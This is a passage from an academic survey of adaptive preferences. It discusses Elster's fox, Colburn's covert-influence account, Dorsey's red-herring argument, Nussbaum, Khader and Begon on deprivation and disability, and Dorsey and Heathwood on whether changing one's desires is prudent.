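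Perhaps the difference is that the fox's wants changed without his noticing. Elster says that adaptation happens "behind my back". But most wants form this way, including innocent ones. Hardly anyone deliberately cultivates a desire for sleep, and a plausible ideal of autonomy would not count acting on that desire against us.

Elster also contrasts drives with higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. The fox's drive to relieve tension changes what he wants, while the Stoic acts on a wish to be a certain kind of person. Colburn points out that this differs from the contrast between unconscious and conscious change. Someone who is constantly hungry might consciously cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more of it, and so use one ordinary desire to reshape another. A higher-order preference can also change what a person wants without her noticing.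 Still, Colburn finds the contrast between drives and higher-order preferences more promising than the others, because it would allow Elster to borrow an established theory of autonomy.

### Approving of one's own wants

*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) calls Harry Frankfurt's account the most influential explanation of what makes a desire a person's own. On this account, the person must want to have the desire and want it to lead her to act. She must also be satisfied with this higher-order want, meaning that she has no aversion to it at a still higher level. The trombonist wants to play, is glad that she wants to, wants this desire to move her to act, and has no objection to being glad. So her desire is her own, whatever part her lips played in forming it.

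An obvious objection is that the higher-order want seems to need approval too, and so does that approval, without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of hierarchical theory by how they respond. Structural theories, such as Frankfurt's, make autonomy depend on how a person's attitudes fit together, while procedural theories, such as Gerald Dworkin's, make it depend also on how she came to hold them. Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept or change them in light of higher-order ones. He adds that hypnosis, manipulation and similar influences must not have subverted the reflection, but has no general account of which influences subvert it.

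Marilyn Friedman devised a case that shows why approval may not be enough. As *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* describes it, a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband to an oppressive degree. She strongly wishes not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong higher-order preference not to have such disobedient wishes.

If approval settles which desires have authority, her wish to leave the dishes has none, and she should try to get rid of it. Many of us would say the opposite, because her upbringing seems not to have shaped her reluctance, and we distrust her disapproval of it. Colburn adds that her disapproval might itself be an adaptation to a society that gave independent-minded women few options. In that case, asking what she endorses means using an adapted attitude to judge a desire that isn't adapted. And if she gave up her wish for the sake of obedience,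 the contrast between drives and higher-order preferences would make this character planning, and so harmless. Elster allows that higher-order wants can lack autonomy, as in an addiction to willpower, but he doesn't think such cases are of central importance.

The same case threatens the last step of Bruckner's argument, since this woman does reject her wish. He could reply that she must also reflect on how she acquired her attitudes, and that doing so may lead her to doubt her love of obedience. It might, but a thorough upbringing would also have taught her that girls should be raised this way, and then she would approve of the process as well.

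A person's disapproval of her own desire does sometimes matter. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) gives the example of a reluctant smoker who wishes she weren't addicted. It seems odd to say that her life goes better when she satisfies the craving. The smoker and the obedient wife each disapprove of a desire they have, yet we side with the smoker's disapproval and against the wife's. Something besides this shared structure must explain the difference. It might be how each woman came to disapprove, or whether what she wants is bad for her.

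The simple desire-based theory avoids the problem with the wife's case. On this theory, her wish to leave the dishes gives her a reason to leave them, her wish to be obedient gives her a reason to wash them, and neither desire can cancel the other's reason. The drawback is that the smoker's craving also gives her a reason to smoke, however much she hates having it. A value theorist can get both cases right by looking at what smoking does to the smoker and at the unfairness of the wife's arrangement with her husband.

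### Influences that have to stay hidden

Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but defines autonomy differently. For Colburn, an autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. Deciding for herself requires *endorsement*, which means that she would judge certain things valuable if she thought about it, even if she never has. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, a woman gifted as both a geneticist and a pianist goes into cancer research without consciously comparing the two lives. Colburn counts this as an implicit endorsement because she knew the alternatives and could have explained her choice. Deciding for herself also requires *independence*, which means that nothing interferes with this reflection in a way that stops the decision from being hers.

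According to Colburn, *covert influence* would interfere. He means an explanation of a preference that the person is necessarily unaware of, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew about it. An explanation she merely happens not to know doesn't count.

Colburn illustrates this with an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too fast for anyone to notice, and people leave their seats wanting some. (The story comes from an experiment that a market researcher later admitted faking.) Suppose the manager tells one customer what he did. Her desire may vanish. She may keep it because she thinks of good reasons to eat ice cream, in which case, Colburn says, those reasons now explain it. Or she may resent the desire but be unable to shake it off, so it becomes an unwanted craving. In all three cases, she no longer sincerely holds a preference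 that the flashed frames explain.

Colburn later made the definition more exact. An explanation of a preference is covert if

(a) certain true propositions, together with general laws, necessitate the preference;

(b) the person does not believe all of them; and

(c) it could not be that (a) is true and (b) is false.

Only one part of the explanation has to be hidden from the customer. She knows that she chose to go to the cinema and that she can see, and both facts help explain her desire, but the flashed frames can explain it only while she doesn't know about them.

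The fox fits this account well. He thinks he no longer wants the grapes because they are sour. If he realised that he thinks them sour only because he can't reach them, he could no longer explain his preference that way. The Stoic, however, knows exactly why he is changing his wants. So Colburn has a principled way to separate the two that doesn't condemn the desire for sleep.

The trombonist is on the Stoic's side of this line, although she never planned anything. She knows that she turned to the trombone because of her lips, and she still wants to play it. If the definition of adaptive preferences includes hers, only some adaptive preferences have the fault of covert influence. Colburn defines adaptation as unconscious and says it is always covert. But he also insists that an unconscious process need not be covert, and surely some people adapt without noticing, learn of it later, and still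 want the same thing.

Other philosophers have looked for the fault in the history of a preference instead. On John Christman's account, as Colburn presents it, a preference is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she been aware of it. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that limited her ability to reflect, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Colburn thinks this account may well pick out the right preferences but doesn't explain why their history matters. He thinks it matters because it can make a person opaque to herself. Christman's resistance condition also relies on an earlier self whose opinion may be a poor guide. Two years ago the trombonist might have fought against losing her love of the trumpet, as people in love often dread getting over it, but this hardly shows that her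 preference today lacks authority.

### Causes and justifications

Bruckner replied that Colburn had not shown that anything is wrong with covertly influenced preferences. In the notes to his reply, he suspects Colburn of confusing two senses of "reason". The flashed frames are a causal reason for the customer's desire because they produced it, while the taste of ice cream on a warm evening is a justificatory reason because it counts in favour of having some. She can be wrong about the cause and still right that the ice cream would be delicious. Saying that she doesn't know the "real reason" for her desire makes it easy to move from the true claim that she doesn't know its cause to the claim that nothing justifies it.

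Bruckner also distinguishes between explaining why someone acquired a preference and explaining why she keeps it. Colburn says that when the customer learns about the frames and still wants ice cream, the explanation of her preference changes. But the frames still explain how she acquired the desire, and only the explanation of why she keeps it has changed.

This creates a difficulty for Colburn's account. If a preference is defective because a covert influence produced it, then it stays defective even if the customer happily eats ice cream for thirty years knowing about the trick, which is hard to believe. If the influence matters only while it sustains the preference, then a preference is sound as long as the person would willingly keep it once she knew about the influence. But this is close to Bruckner's own view. He mentions adding a condition about repudiation to Colburn's account, presumably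 that covert influence spoils a preference only if the person would reject the preference on finding out, and he sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic.

Colburn doesn't discuss this reply in his 2015 chapter, but he gives a further argument. A man who wants to learn the piano may explain that he thinks piano music is valuable, and an outside observer would normally give the same explanation. When a covert influence has shaped his preference, the observer's explanation differs from his. Colburn argues that we let people's preferences help determine what is good for them because we think their perspective on their own lives has authority, and that it loses this authority when something they can't see explains what they want.

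The argument is stronger for some preferences than for others. Suppose a cult member wants to hand over her savings because she believes Zeus demands it. Her desire depends on this explanation, so if a hypnotist planted it, nothing is left to support the desire. A desire for ice cream doesn't depend on an explanation in this way. In the blind-choice experiment, participants saw a flash of nonsense letters, wrongly thought they had picked a holiday destination from it, and then rated that destination higher. They could not have correctly explained their new liking, and might have lost it if they had been told the true explanation. But if a participant flew to Greece and loved it, it would be odd to say that the trip did her no good.

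It can be a mistake to drop a preference after learning where it came from. A man who discovers that he took up jazz at seventeen to impress a girl may be too embarrassed to keep enjoying it. His embarrassment doesn't show that he had no reason to listen to jazz during the years he loved it.

### Can a want that isn't autonomous still give a reason?

Even if a preference isn't autonomous, it would take a further argument to show that it gives no reason. On the simple desire-based theory, a preference gives a reason as long as the person has it. On a value-based theory, the cinema customer still has a reason to buy ice cream if she will enjoy it. Colburn can say that satisfying an inauthentic preference doesn't in itself make her life go better and still accept that the pleasure does.

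Elster's main argument about autonomy and welfare also doesn't show that adapted preferences give no reasons. In *Sour grapes*, he imagines that people were content with what they had before the Industrial Revolution, and that industrialisation then gave them more but led them to want even more, which left them frustrated. We can illustrate this with invented figures for their total satisfaction.

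| Society | Judged by their old wants | Judged by their new wants |
|---|---|---|
| Before industrialisation | 10 | 4 |
| Industrialised | 8 | 7 |
| Industrialised, with more benefits | 8 | 12 |

People's satisfaction falls from 10 to 7, although given their new wants they would hate to go back. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to say that they should have stayed as they were. Elster finds this unacceptable, because the smallest loss of welfare can't always count for more than the largest gain in autonomy. He says we do not want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

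But Elster treats the 10 as real welfare. He says that releasing people from adaptive preferences may be good for their autonomy and bad for their welfare, and this conflict could not arise if satisfying an adapted want were worth nothing. So the example supports the view that autonomy can outweigh the reasons that adapted preferences give, rather than the view that adaptation cancels those reasons. Elster is also comparing whole societies, while the trombonist is deciding between a trombone and a piano. Her autonomy is hardly at stake, so there may be nothing to outweigh the reason her preference gives.

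### Is adaptation a red herring?

Dorsey thinks adaptation can't be what makes the typical examples of adaptive preferences problematic, if they are problematic, so it is a mistake to treat these preferences as a reason to revise theories of morality, personal good or political justice. Philosophers have often treated them this way because preferences seem to count in all three areas and adaptive preferences look like exceptions.

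We can examine this claim by testing each proposed defect in two ways. In the *explanatory test*, we ask whether the defect would explain why the typical examples make us uneasy. In the *red herring test*, we ask whether adaptation matters to that explanation, or whether a preference with the same defect but a different origin would be just as bad.

Objective badness does well on the explanatory test, since there is certainly ground for concern when someone prefers a life that is bad for her. But the life would be just as bad for a person who had wanted it since childhood with every alternative open to her. The trombonist did adapt, but prefers something perfectly good. So the concern here depends on what the person prefers, whether or not she adapted.

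Lack of autonomy seems more promising, since it concerns how preferences form. Yet a cult member can lack autonomy even if many other lives were open to him, and the Stoic, whose wants are adaptive on the broader definition, can be fully autonomous. A theorist who cares about autonomy can therefore appeal to it directly, without mentioning adaptation. Adaptation may still be what took away the fox's autonomy, and a particular preference could be defective because it adapted. Similarly, a man can die because he drank arsenic, even though other poisons kill and tiny doses of arsenic don't. This objection is fair, but it does little to weaken Dorsey's point about theories, because a general theory doesn't need a special clause about adaptation, just as a general theory of death doesn't need one about arsenic.

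Another proposal is that people who adapt are biased towards the likely. It relies on a principle we can call Independence, that how much a person wants a thing shouldn't depend on how likely she is to get it. Independence has some force. Given a choice between a 90 per cent chance of £10 and a 1 per cent chance of £500, it makes sense to take the first, which is worth £9 on average against £5. But someone who concluded that £10 is better to have than £500 would be confused. This defect is much closer to adaptation, so it is harder to dismiss as irrelevant, but it does worse on the explanatory test. The trombonist violates Independence too, and there seems to be nothing wrong with her preference. How much she wants a sum of money ought to reflect its value, but there is no similar scale on which she ought to like the piano more. And someone who ranked £10 above £500 for a reason unrelated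 to likelihood would be just as confused.

Someone could still insist that being adaptive is a defect in its own right, with no further explanation. This proposal is about adaptation itself, but it explains very little. It also has to apply to the trombonist. Suppose the trombonist and the woman who has always preferred the trombone both want the last trombone in a shop, and that they want it equally and would enjoy it equally. The proposal implies that the trombonist has less reason to buy it, or none. It is hard to believe that the shop assistant could learn anything about their reasons by asking about the shape of their lips.

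These results leave open whether the origin of a preference sometimes matters. Dorsey's conclusion is only about adaptation, so hypnosis, deceit or threats might still deprive a preference of authority. His conclusion also does not count against the narrower complaints of Bovens and Eftekhari, who criticize how some people adjust their reasons.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination, just as two medicines may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Adaptation might matter only when what a person has come to prefer is bad for her, and the philosopher Serene Khader has proposed an account that combines bad content with bad conditions of formation. The trombonist's case can't rule this out, because nothing bad has happened to her. Defenders of a combined account would have to show that a preference's origin adds something to the badness of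 its content, and doesn't merely explain where bad content tends to come from.

### Origin as evidence

The second possibility is important even if Dorsey is right about everything else. A feature can be evidence of a defect without being a defect itself. For example, a car that has been in a flood may run perfectly, but a buyer should still have the engine checked.

Suppose 10 of every 100 preferences people form with all the options open rest on a misjudgement of what they turned down, compared with 30 of every 100 adapted preferences. Learning that a preference has adapted then raises the chance of a misjudgement from 10 to 30 per cent. These figures are invented, but some such difference is plausible, since people who received poor feedback in Sjåstad's experiments underestimated how happy a later success would make them. Even so, 70 of the 100 adapted preferences would be free of this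 fault, which fits Bruckner's presumption in their favour.

The origin of a preference also loses its value as evidence once we can examine the preference directly. If the trombonist borrows a piano for a month, plays it with an open mind and finds that she had judged it fairly, we learn nothing more from the shape of her lips about whether she misjudged it. Careers and marriages are much harder to test this way than instruments, so in those cases the origin of a preference may be among the best evidence anyone has. But if her judgement of the piano was fair all along, her preference gave her as much reason before the month as after it.

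## Should others act on preferences adapted to deprivation or disability?

Whether the trombonist buys a trombone or a piano is mostly her own business. Adaptation is more worrying when others must decide what to do for people who have adapted, such as a government choosing which villages to supply with clean water or a doctor advising a patient. What others have reason to do for a person can differ from what she has reason to do herself. Suppose Owen owes Ruth £500. After years of excuses she has stopped wanting the money, and she may have no reason to spend her evenings chasing it. But Owen still has a reason to pay, because Ruth never released him from the debt.

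### When wants decide who gets what

In *Sour grapes*, Elster objects to utilitarianism on the ground that people's wants shouldn't settle an allocation that shaped them. The objection also applies to public services. Suppose a council divides 100 hours of nursing a week between two villages with the same illnesses. It gives 80 hours to the upper village and 20 to the lower one, and after ten years the people in each village want exactly what they get. A survey of their wants would support keeping this division. But if the council had started by giving 20 hours to the upper village and 80 to the lower one, and wants had adapted in the same way, the survey would have supported that division instead. The wants can't justify either division, because in each case the division produced them.

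People's wants seldom adapt so completely, but partial adaptation also distorts the result. If the lower village had come to want 40 hours and the upper village still wanted 80, a council that divided the hours in proportion to wants would give the lower village about 33 and the upper village about 67, even though the two villages are equally ill.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks poverty often changes people's preferences in this way. LibreTexts quotes his remark that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still rate high in happiness or desire-fulfilment if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen therefore rejects happiness and desire-fulfilment as measures of how well off people are. He favours the *capability approach*, which is based on what people are actually able to do and be.

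Sen's examples include the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Jessica Begon points out that such people aren't obviously fooling themselves the way the fox is. Many know that they are suffering and work hard to suppress it. If so, some of them may not have changed their preferences.

### Jayamma at the brick kiln

Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. She did not protest, and Nussbaum says she seemed not to see this as a wrong. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until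 a government programme encouraged them to think differently about their situation. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

Nussbaum uses these cases against *subjective welfarism*, the view that all existing preferences count equally in social choice. She argues that this view would commit us to saying that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are because she has accepted them. Nussbaum also rejects what she calls *platonism*, the view that people's actual wants are basically irrelevant to what is good for them. She thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the improvements and wouldn't go back. She starts from a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health, which she defends by independent argument and then compares with what informed people want. She is mainly concerned with the basic principles that a constitution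 should guarantee, and allows that preferences may be a good guide elsewhere.

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, denies that Jayamma's preferences have adapted. On Baber's reading, she ranks her possible situations like this:

better job without frustration ≻ present job without frustration ≻ present job with frustration.

Jayamma has good evidence that women like her don't get better jobs, so she does as well as she can by not dwelling on them. She resembles the tenant who would love a garden, except that she has stopped yearning for what she can't have. Baber argues that a person may prefer something without craving it, because a preference is a disposition to choose. On this view Jayamma still prefers a better job, so a utilitarian who wants to satisfy preferences has good reason to help her find one.

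Baber says the same about Vasanti, a woman in Nussbaum's book who stayed for years with a violent husband. Vasanti thought she would be homeless if she left. When her family turned out to be willing to take her in, she went. She had been wrong about her options, but she had never preferred a home with beatings to one without them.

Baber's test is whether people take a better option once they believe they can get it. In 1973, bank robbers in Stockholm held several employees hostage in a vault. The hostages became attached to the robbers, refused official help, and defended them after being released. Baber thinks the hostages' preferences really had changed, unlike those of Vasanti and the women in Andhra Pradesh, who took better options when they could.

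This observation can't settle the matter by itself, because some people may adapt only while an option is unavailable, as Elster expected. To find out whether Jayamma is one of them, we would also have to ask her, while the better job was still unavailable, what she would choose.

| Jayamma's preference | Which job would she choose if she could have either? (asked beforehand) | What does she do when offered the better job? |
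|---|---|---|
| Never adapted | The better job | Takes it |
| Adapted only while the better job is out of reach | Her present job | Takes it |
| Adapted for good | Her present job | Turns it down |

Baber doubts that the women in Andhra Pradesh would have said beforehand that they liked dirty water. That is surely right about water, but it is less clear what Jayamma would have said about equal pay or her husband's right to his own wages. What people say and what they choose can also be misleading evidence of what they prefer. A worker may praise her job because the foreman is listening, or turn down a better one because she doubts it will last.

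Survey answers are similarly hard to interpret. Baber cites World Bank figures showing that the share of women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 to 21 per cent in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39 to 10 per cent in Benin over a similar period. Baber suggests that many of the women were reporting the local rules, and began to distinguish these from what is right as they learned how people live elsewhere. If so, the fall need not reflect a rapid change in what women want. A woman may also sincerely accept such a rule without preferring to live under it.

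But Baber counts as a preference only what a person would choose given all the relevant information. On this definition, a woman already prefers an alternative she has never heard of if she would choose it once she knew about it. Baber therefore settles part of the dispute by definition, since Nussbaum is asking about the wants women actually have.

It is uncertain how common adaptation to deprivation is. LibreTexts describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a large group of people born in Britain in 1970. Their aspirations varied with social background, and past deprivation strongly influenced whether those who were able to stay in full-time education at sixteen did so. Baber could reply that some who left needed wages or reasonably expected to gain less from staying. David Clark reviewed evidence from poorer countries and found only limited support for the claim that people there adapt.

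### Does it matter where a harmful preference came from?

Serene Khader agrees with Nussbaum that we can't identify the troubling preferences without some idea of what is good for people, though she thinks a rough idea of basic flourishing is enough. LibreTexts quotes her definition. A preference is adaptive, in her sense, if

1. it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
2. it formed under conditions that were not conducive to her basic flourishing; and
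3. we do not think she would have formed it under conditions that were.

The first condition excludes a poor woman's preference for pineapple over mango, which does her no harm. The second excludes dangerous tastes that people acquire in good circumstances. A bullfighter who grew up in comfort, with many other careers open to him, risks his life, but his preference for bullfighting is not an adaptation to deprivation.

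If Dorsey is right that adaptation can't be what makes such preferences problematic, the first condition alone seems to explain why we should be concerned. A woman who grew up poor and a woman from a comfortable home may both prefer to eat last, when little food is left. It is hard to see how the first woman's childhood makes her present hunger worse for her.

Khader's other conditions are more useful for deciding how to respond. If the first woman would not have wanted to eat last in better circumstances, improving her circumstances might help, whereas the bullfighter already has plenty of alternatives. If the woman was poor because of an injustice, somebody may owe her redress. Dorsey could accept all of this, since his claim is about what makes a preference problematic, not about how to respond to it.

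In later work, which Begon quotes, Khader says that adaptive preferences would disappear if the person had better conditions or information. Calling a preference adaptive is then a prediction that could turn out to be false. But this definition excludes a woman who has adapted permanently, although she may be the person deprivation has affected most. The earlier definition includes her, because it depends only on whether she would have formed the preference in the first place.

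Khader also warns that outsiders can misdiagnose adaptive preferences. They may blame a woman's psychology when the problem is a lack of options, overlook a trade-off she has made between two parts of her well-being, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. According to a review of her book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she wants us to treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among the few options they have.

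Whether such trade-offs count as adaptive preferences is disputed. The thesis *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl will survive only by marrying a man with money. On Khader's classification this would be a type of adaptive preference, but the thesis rejects that classification and reserves the term for psychological traits. This seems the better usage, since the mother presumably wants her daughter to eat and to stay unmarried but can't have both.

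### Whose word counts about disability?

Disabled people often report that their lives go well. According to Begon, a growing body of evidence suggests that they rate their own welfare no lower than non-disabled people do, and sometimes higher. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) called this the *disability paradox*, because many non-disabled people think of disability as one of the worst things that could happen to them. Many disabled people also refuse cures.

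One explanation of the high ratings is that these people have lowered their standards. If a man rates his life at 7 out of 10 both before and after losing the use of his legs, his second 7 might correspond to a 5 on his old scale. But his life may also be as good as it was, perhaps because he has found other things to do and has good friends. Asking him about specifics such as pain, work and company would help tell which is true, because a change of standards would affect those answers less.

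The views of non-disabled people can be doubted for similar reasons. Someone who has always been able to hear has experienced only one of the two lives, as has someone who has always been deaf, and either may have grown fond of the life she has. To learn from people who can compare the two, we should ask those who became deaf as adults or gained hearing late, though they may find the change itself hard.

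Elizabeth Barnes objects to how people use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss such testimony. According to Begon, Barnes warns that people who misapply the idea may only entrench their existing biases. The reasoning can easily become circular. Someone who assumes that disability makes a life worse will conclude that contented disabled people must have adapted, and will then discount what they say, so nothing they say could count against the assumption. Begon adds that unjustified mistrust of this kind may be an *epistemic injustice*, a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge.

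Barnes thinks some versions of the capability approach are circular. If bodily health is on the list of basic goods and disability counts as lacking it, then a preference for a disabled life is unreliable by definition. Begon replies that we can describe the goods more abstractly. A paraplegic woman who thinks walking is unimportant may still value mobility, which a good wheelchair and level pavements can give her.

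Barnes proposes that a preference is unreliable when it clearly clashes with the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. This test fits the case of a woman who says she wants to stay with a violent husband but lives in fear of him. Begon thinks it misses people who have absorbed more ordinary prejudices and feel no conflict. The test may also count too many preferences as unreliable, since many people are anxious about jobs or children they wouldn't give up.

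### Her interests and what others owe her

Begon argues that no single account of adaptive preferences can serve every purpose, because a preference may be a good guide to someone's interests but a bad guide to what others owe them, or the reverse. She calls a preference *well-being adaptive* if it depends on what Colburn calls a covert influence, and so is a poor guide to the person's interests. She calls it *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what the person is entitled to. The following cases are based on hers.

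| Case | A good guide to her interests as things stand? | A good guide to what others owe her? |
|---|---|---|
| A deaf woman doesn't want music in her life, because of influences she would reject if she knew of them | No | Justice is not at stake if she has access to other kinds of art |
| A disabled woman avoids a university that treats disabled students badly, but would go to an accessible one | Yes | Her choice is not, though her wish for an accessible one is |
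| Biased employers shut a woman out, and she deliberately learns to care more about friends and hobbies than about work | Yes | No |
| A woman has learned that education is not for people like her, and approves of having learned it | Yes, given her present values | No |

The woman who has learned to live without work has done so knowingly, through character planning, and may be better off for it. Her new preference may well give her a reason to spend the morning on a hobby instead of writing another application, but it doesn't give employers a reason to keep turning disabled people away.

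Begon says that the preferences in the last two cases are not autonomous, because these women lacked acceptable alternatives or learned to think of themselves as unworthy. But we may not need to appeal to autonomy. If a theory of justice entitles everyone to a fair chance of a job, the employers wronged the woman however freely she chose her hobbies afterwards. Dorsey's point then applies again, since the entitlement is the reason for others to act. Because she has adapted, they shouldn't treat her contentment as evidence that they have met the entitlement or that she has waived it.

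Rosa Terlazzo also wants to identify adaptive preferences without insulting the people who have them. As Begon presents her view, we should ask whether someone has reflected on a preference while she had valuable alternatives that she could see herself pursuing. Terlazzo considers only preferences that are central to a person's plans or sense of herself. She also distinguishes a general capacity for autonomy from its exercise in a particular case, so a woman may be able to run her own life and yet never have had a proper chance to think about whether to study.

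This removes some of the insult, especially if Begon is right that almost everyone has some preferences that depend on hidden influences. Oppressed people differ in that their adaptations more often concern things to which they are entitled. A contented disabled man might still resent a stranger examining his preferences when nobody examines the stranger's.

Doctors face this problem when a patient refuses something that could help her. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026) proposes that they look at how the patient's outlook and surroundings have shaped each other since long before she came to the clinic, rather than judge her preference in isolation. They would study the norms and material conditions that made some options seem viable to her, and how she has interpreted and dealt with those pressures. Suppose a woman turns down physiotherapy. She may live two buses away from the clinic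 and have come to think of herself as someone who doesn't make a fuss. A doctor who learned both facts could arrange transport and explain that treatment is not a favour. But if she still refused, the doctor would have to decide whether to accept her answer, and knowing how she arrived at it would not settle that question.

### Offering and overriding

*Paternalism* is interference with a person's choices for her own good. Doubting a person's preference need not lead to paternalism, because doubt can justify offering her an option without justifying forcing it on her.

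Suppose 100 patients have gone without a treatment for years and now say they don't want it. As in the earlier example, 30 of them have misjudged what they are missing, the other 70 have not, and the doctors can't tell which are which. If the doctors offer the treatment again and make it easy to get, some of the 30 may accept, and the 70 can refuse again in a short conversation. If the doctors impose it, they may benefit all 30, but they also force it on 70 people who judged correctly and take the decision away from all 100 patients.

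In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) says that her approach and Sen's partly avoid paternalism because they aim at capability rather than *functioning*, which is what a person does with her opportunities. A government should make sure everyone can eat, but it need not stop anyone from fasting. Baber disagrees with Nussbaum about nearly everything else here, but also thinks the remedy is to give people more options.

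Adding options may not be enough. A woman who would attend an accessible university needs only the university, and Begon thinks planners should ask people like her what it ought to provide. But a woman who has learned that education is not for people like her might ignore it, so Begon also recommends discussion to help her see why education might be valuable and imagine herself at the university. Khader likewise wants development workers to begin by working out with the people concerned how a suspect preference affects their lives, and then to look for a strategy together. This is more intrusive than just adding an option, but the woman can still refuse.

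Offers can also do harm. A deaf woman whose doctor brings up a cure at every appointment may reasonably feel that he thinks her life is a mistake. Money spent on options that nobody uses also can't be spent on other things, so planners have to estimate how many people would use them.

Some of the most important remedies don't involve changing the adapted person's mind or overriding her choices about her own life. Jayamma's employer could pay women the same as men without first persuading her that she deserves it. A law requiring equal pay would mainly restrict his conduct, not hers. But he might respond by hiring fewer women, so lawmakers would have good reason to consult her before passing it.

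## Is it as reasonable to change your desires as to change the world?

Jayamma's wages could come to match her wishes if her employer paid her more or if she stopped wanting more. The first would be more just. But suppose we set aside what others owe her and ask only what is good for her. If a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, Jayamma seems to do as well by losing the wish as by getting the money. The same puzzle arises for anyone who could either pursue a difficult aim or, like the Stoic, cultivate an easier one.

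Theories that base a person's good on her preferences seem to imply that she has as much prudential reason to want what she gets as to get what she wants, which many people find hard to believe. Dorsey argues in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018) that these theories need not imply this, and he returned to the subject in his book *A Theory of Prudence* (2021). Heathwood replies to the book in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change Your Desires …?* (2024). He argues that, as far as a person's own interests go, neither changing her desires to fit the world nor changing the world to fit her desires is better than the other.

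### Faith's pill

Dorsey's example is Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She has the skill and training, and only one set of tests remains. She can take the tests and become an astronaut, or take a pill that will permanently change what she values so that she prefers to stay a pilot.

Dorsey thinks Faith ought to become an astronaut for her own sake. His reason isn't that she would be less happy as a pilot. He accepts that she would be just as well off either way, since after the pill she would value being a pilot as much as she would otherwise have valued being an astronaut. He also isn't worried that the pill might fail. Changing what we want is usually hard, which is a good practical reason not to rely on it, but this pill always works. And if only well-informed preferences matter, we can suppose the pill also changes what Faith would want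 if she were well informed.

Heathwood finds Dorsey's verdict appealing but puzzling, because it is unclear how Faith's own interests could favour one choice if both would be equally good for her.

Dorsey blames the puzzle on a view he calls *Scoreism*. Let W(φ) be how well off Faith would be overall if she did φ. According to Scoreism, she has a prudential reason to do φ if and only if W(φ) is positive, and the reason's strength is W(φ). We need a theory of well-being to find W. Suppose we use the one Heathwood discussed earlier, which says that a person benefits from getting what she wants if she still wants it when she gets it. W might then be 10 for both choices, so Faith would have equally strong reasons for each.

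Scoreism doesn't always have this result. Henry Sidgwick described a view on which a person's future good is what she would desire now if she accurately foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences. Suppose Faith, foreseeing and imagining both lives in this way, now wants the astronaut's life with a strength of 10 and the pilot's life, pill included, with a strength of 4. On Sidgwick's view the astronaut's life is better for her, so a Scoreist can agree with Dorsey about what she should do. But the view also implies that the pilot's life is much worse for Faith than the astronaut's, even if she would spend thirty years loving it.

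Dorsey also complains that a welfare score is only a number, and that numbers aren't valuable in themselves. Heathwood agrees, but thinks a small change can meet the complaint. On what he calls the Standard View, Faith has a prudential reason to do something if and only if it would bring about something good for her, and the reason is as strong as the good is great. The goods now explain the reasons and nobody has to value a score, but the two choices still come out equal. To avoid that result, Dorsey also has to say that some of the goods don't count.

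### Acts that justify themselves

Dorsey starts from what he calls a *prudential ordering*, a list of the things that would make a person better off at a given time, ranked by how good they would be for her. The ordering stays the same over time if pleasure is the only good, but it changes with her desires if her good depends on what she wants. Dorsey thinks her past, present and future orderings bear equally on her reasons.

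Suppose Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for 10 years and has 30 years ahead of her. For simplicity, we can count the years in which she ranks each job first.

| What we count | Years for being an astronaut | Years for being a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All years, if she becomes an astronaut | 40 | 0 |
| All years, if she takes the pill | 10 | 30 |
| Only years that are the same whatever she does | 10 | 0 |

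If we count all the years, whichever choice Faith makes turns out to be the right one. Dorsey finds this unacceptable. He holds that a fact can't count in favour of an act if it would be a reason only because the person performed that act. Being a pilot becomes good for Faith only if she takes the pill, so it can't count in favour of taking it.

Heathwood therefore attributes to Dorsey the view that a person has a prudential reason to do φ if and only if doing φ would bring about something that is, was or will be on one of her prudential orderings *whether or not she does φ*. The strength of the reason depends on how many of these orderings include the thing and how high it ranks on them. This view gives the last row of the table.

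In his 2018 article, Dorsey takes a slightly different view. He counts the desires a person will have in future because she hasn't yet altered them, so Faith's desires over the next 30 years would also support becoming an astronaut. He adds that nothing counts for or against taking the pill as such, so taking it is merely "aprudent", but failing to become an astronaut is imprudent.

Dorsey's ban has little effect on preferences that have already adapted. Suppose Faith takes the pill and the space programme offers her a place the next morning. By then her 10 years of wanting to go and her 30 years of wanting to stay are both fixed, so she has more reason to stay, by 30 years to 10. Likewise, if the trombonist will go on preferring the trombone whichever instrument she buys, that preference still counts. The ban would exclude only the extra attachment she formed by buying the trombone. Dorsey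 is therefore arguing against choosing to adapt, and someone who agrees with him can still hold that people who have adapted have reason to pursue what they now want. But because he also counts past wants, he would have to accept that the trombonist still has some reason to have the surgeon reshape her lips.

### Thinking a little longer

Heathwood asks us to replace the pill with ordinary deliberation. Faith now prefers to become an astronaut. If she thought about the decision a little longer, she would come to prefer staying a pilot, and that preference would last. She can sign up now or keep thinking.

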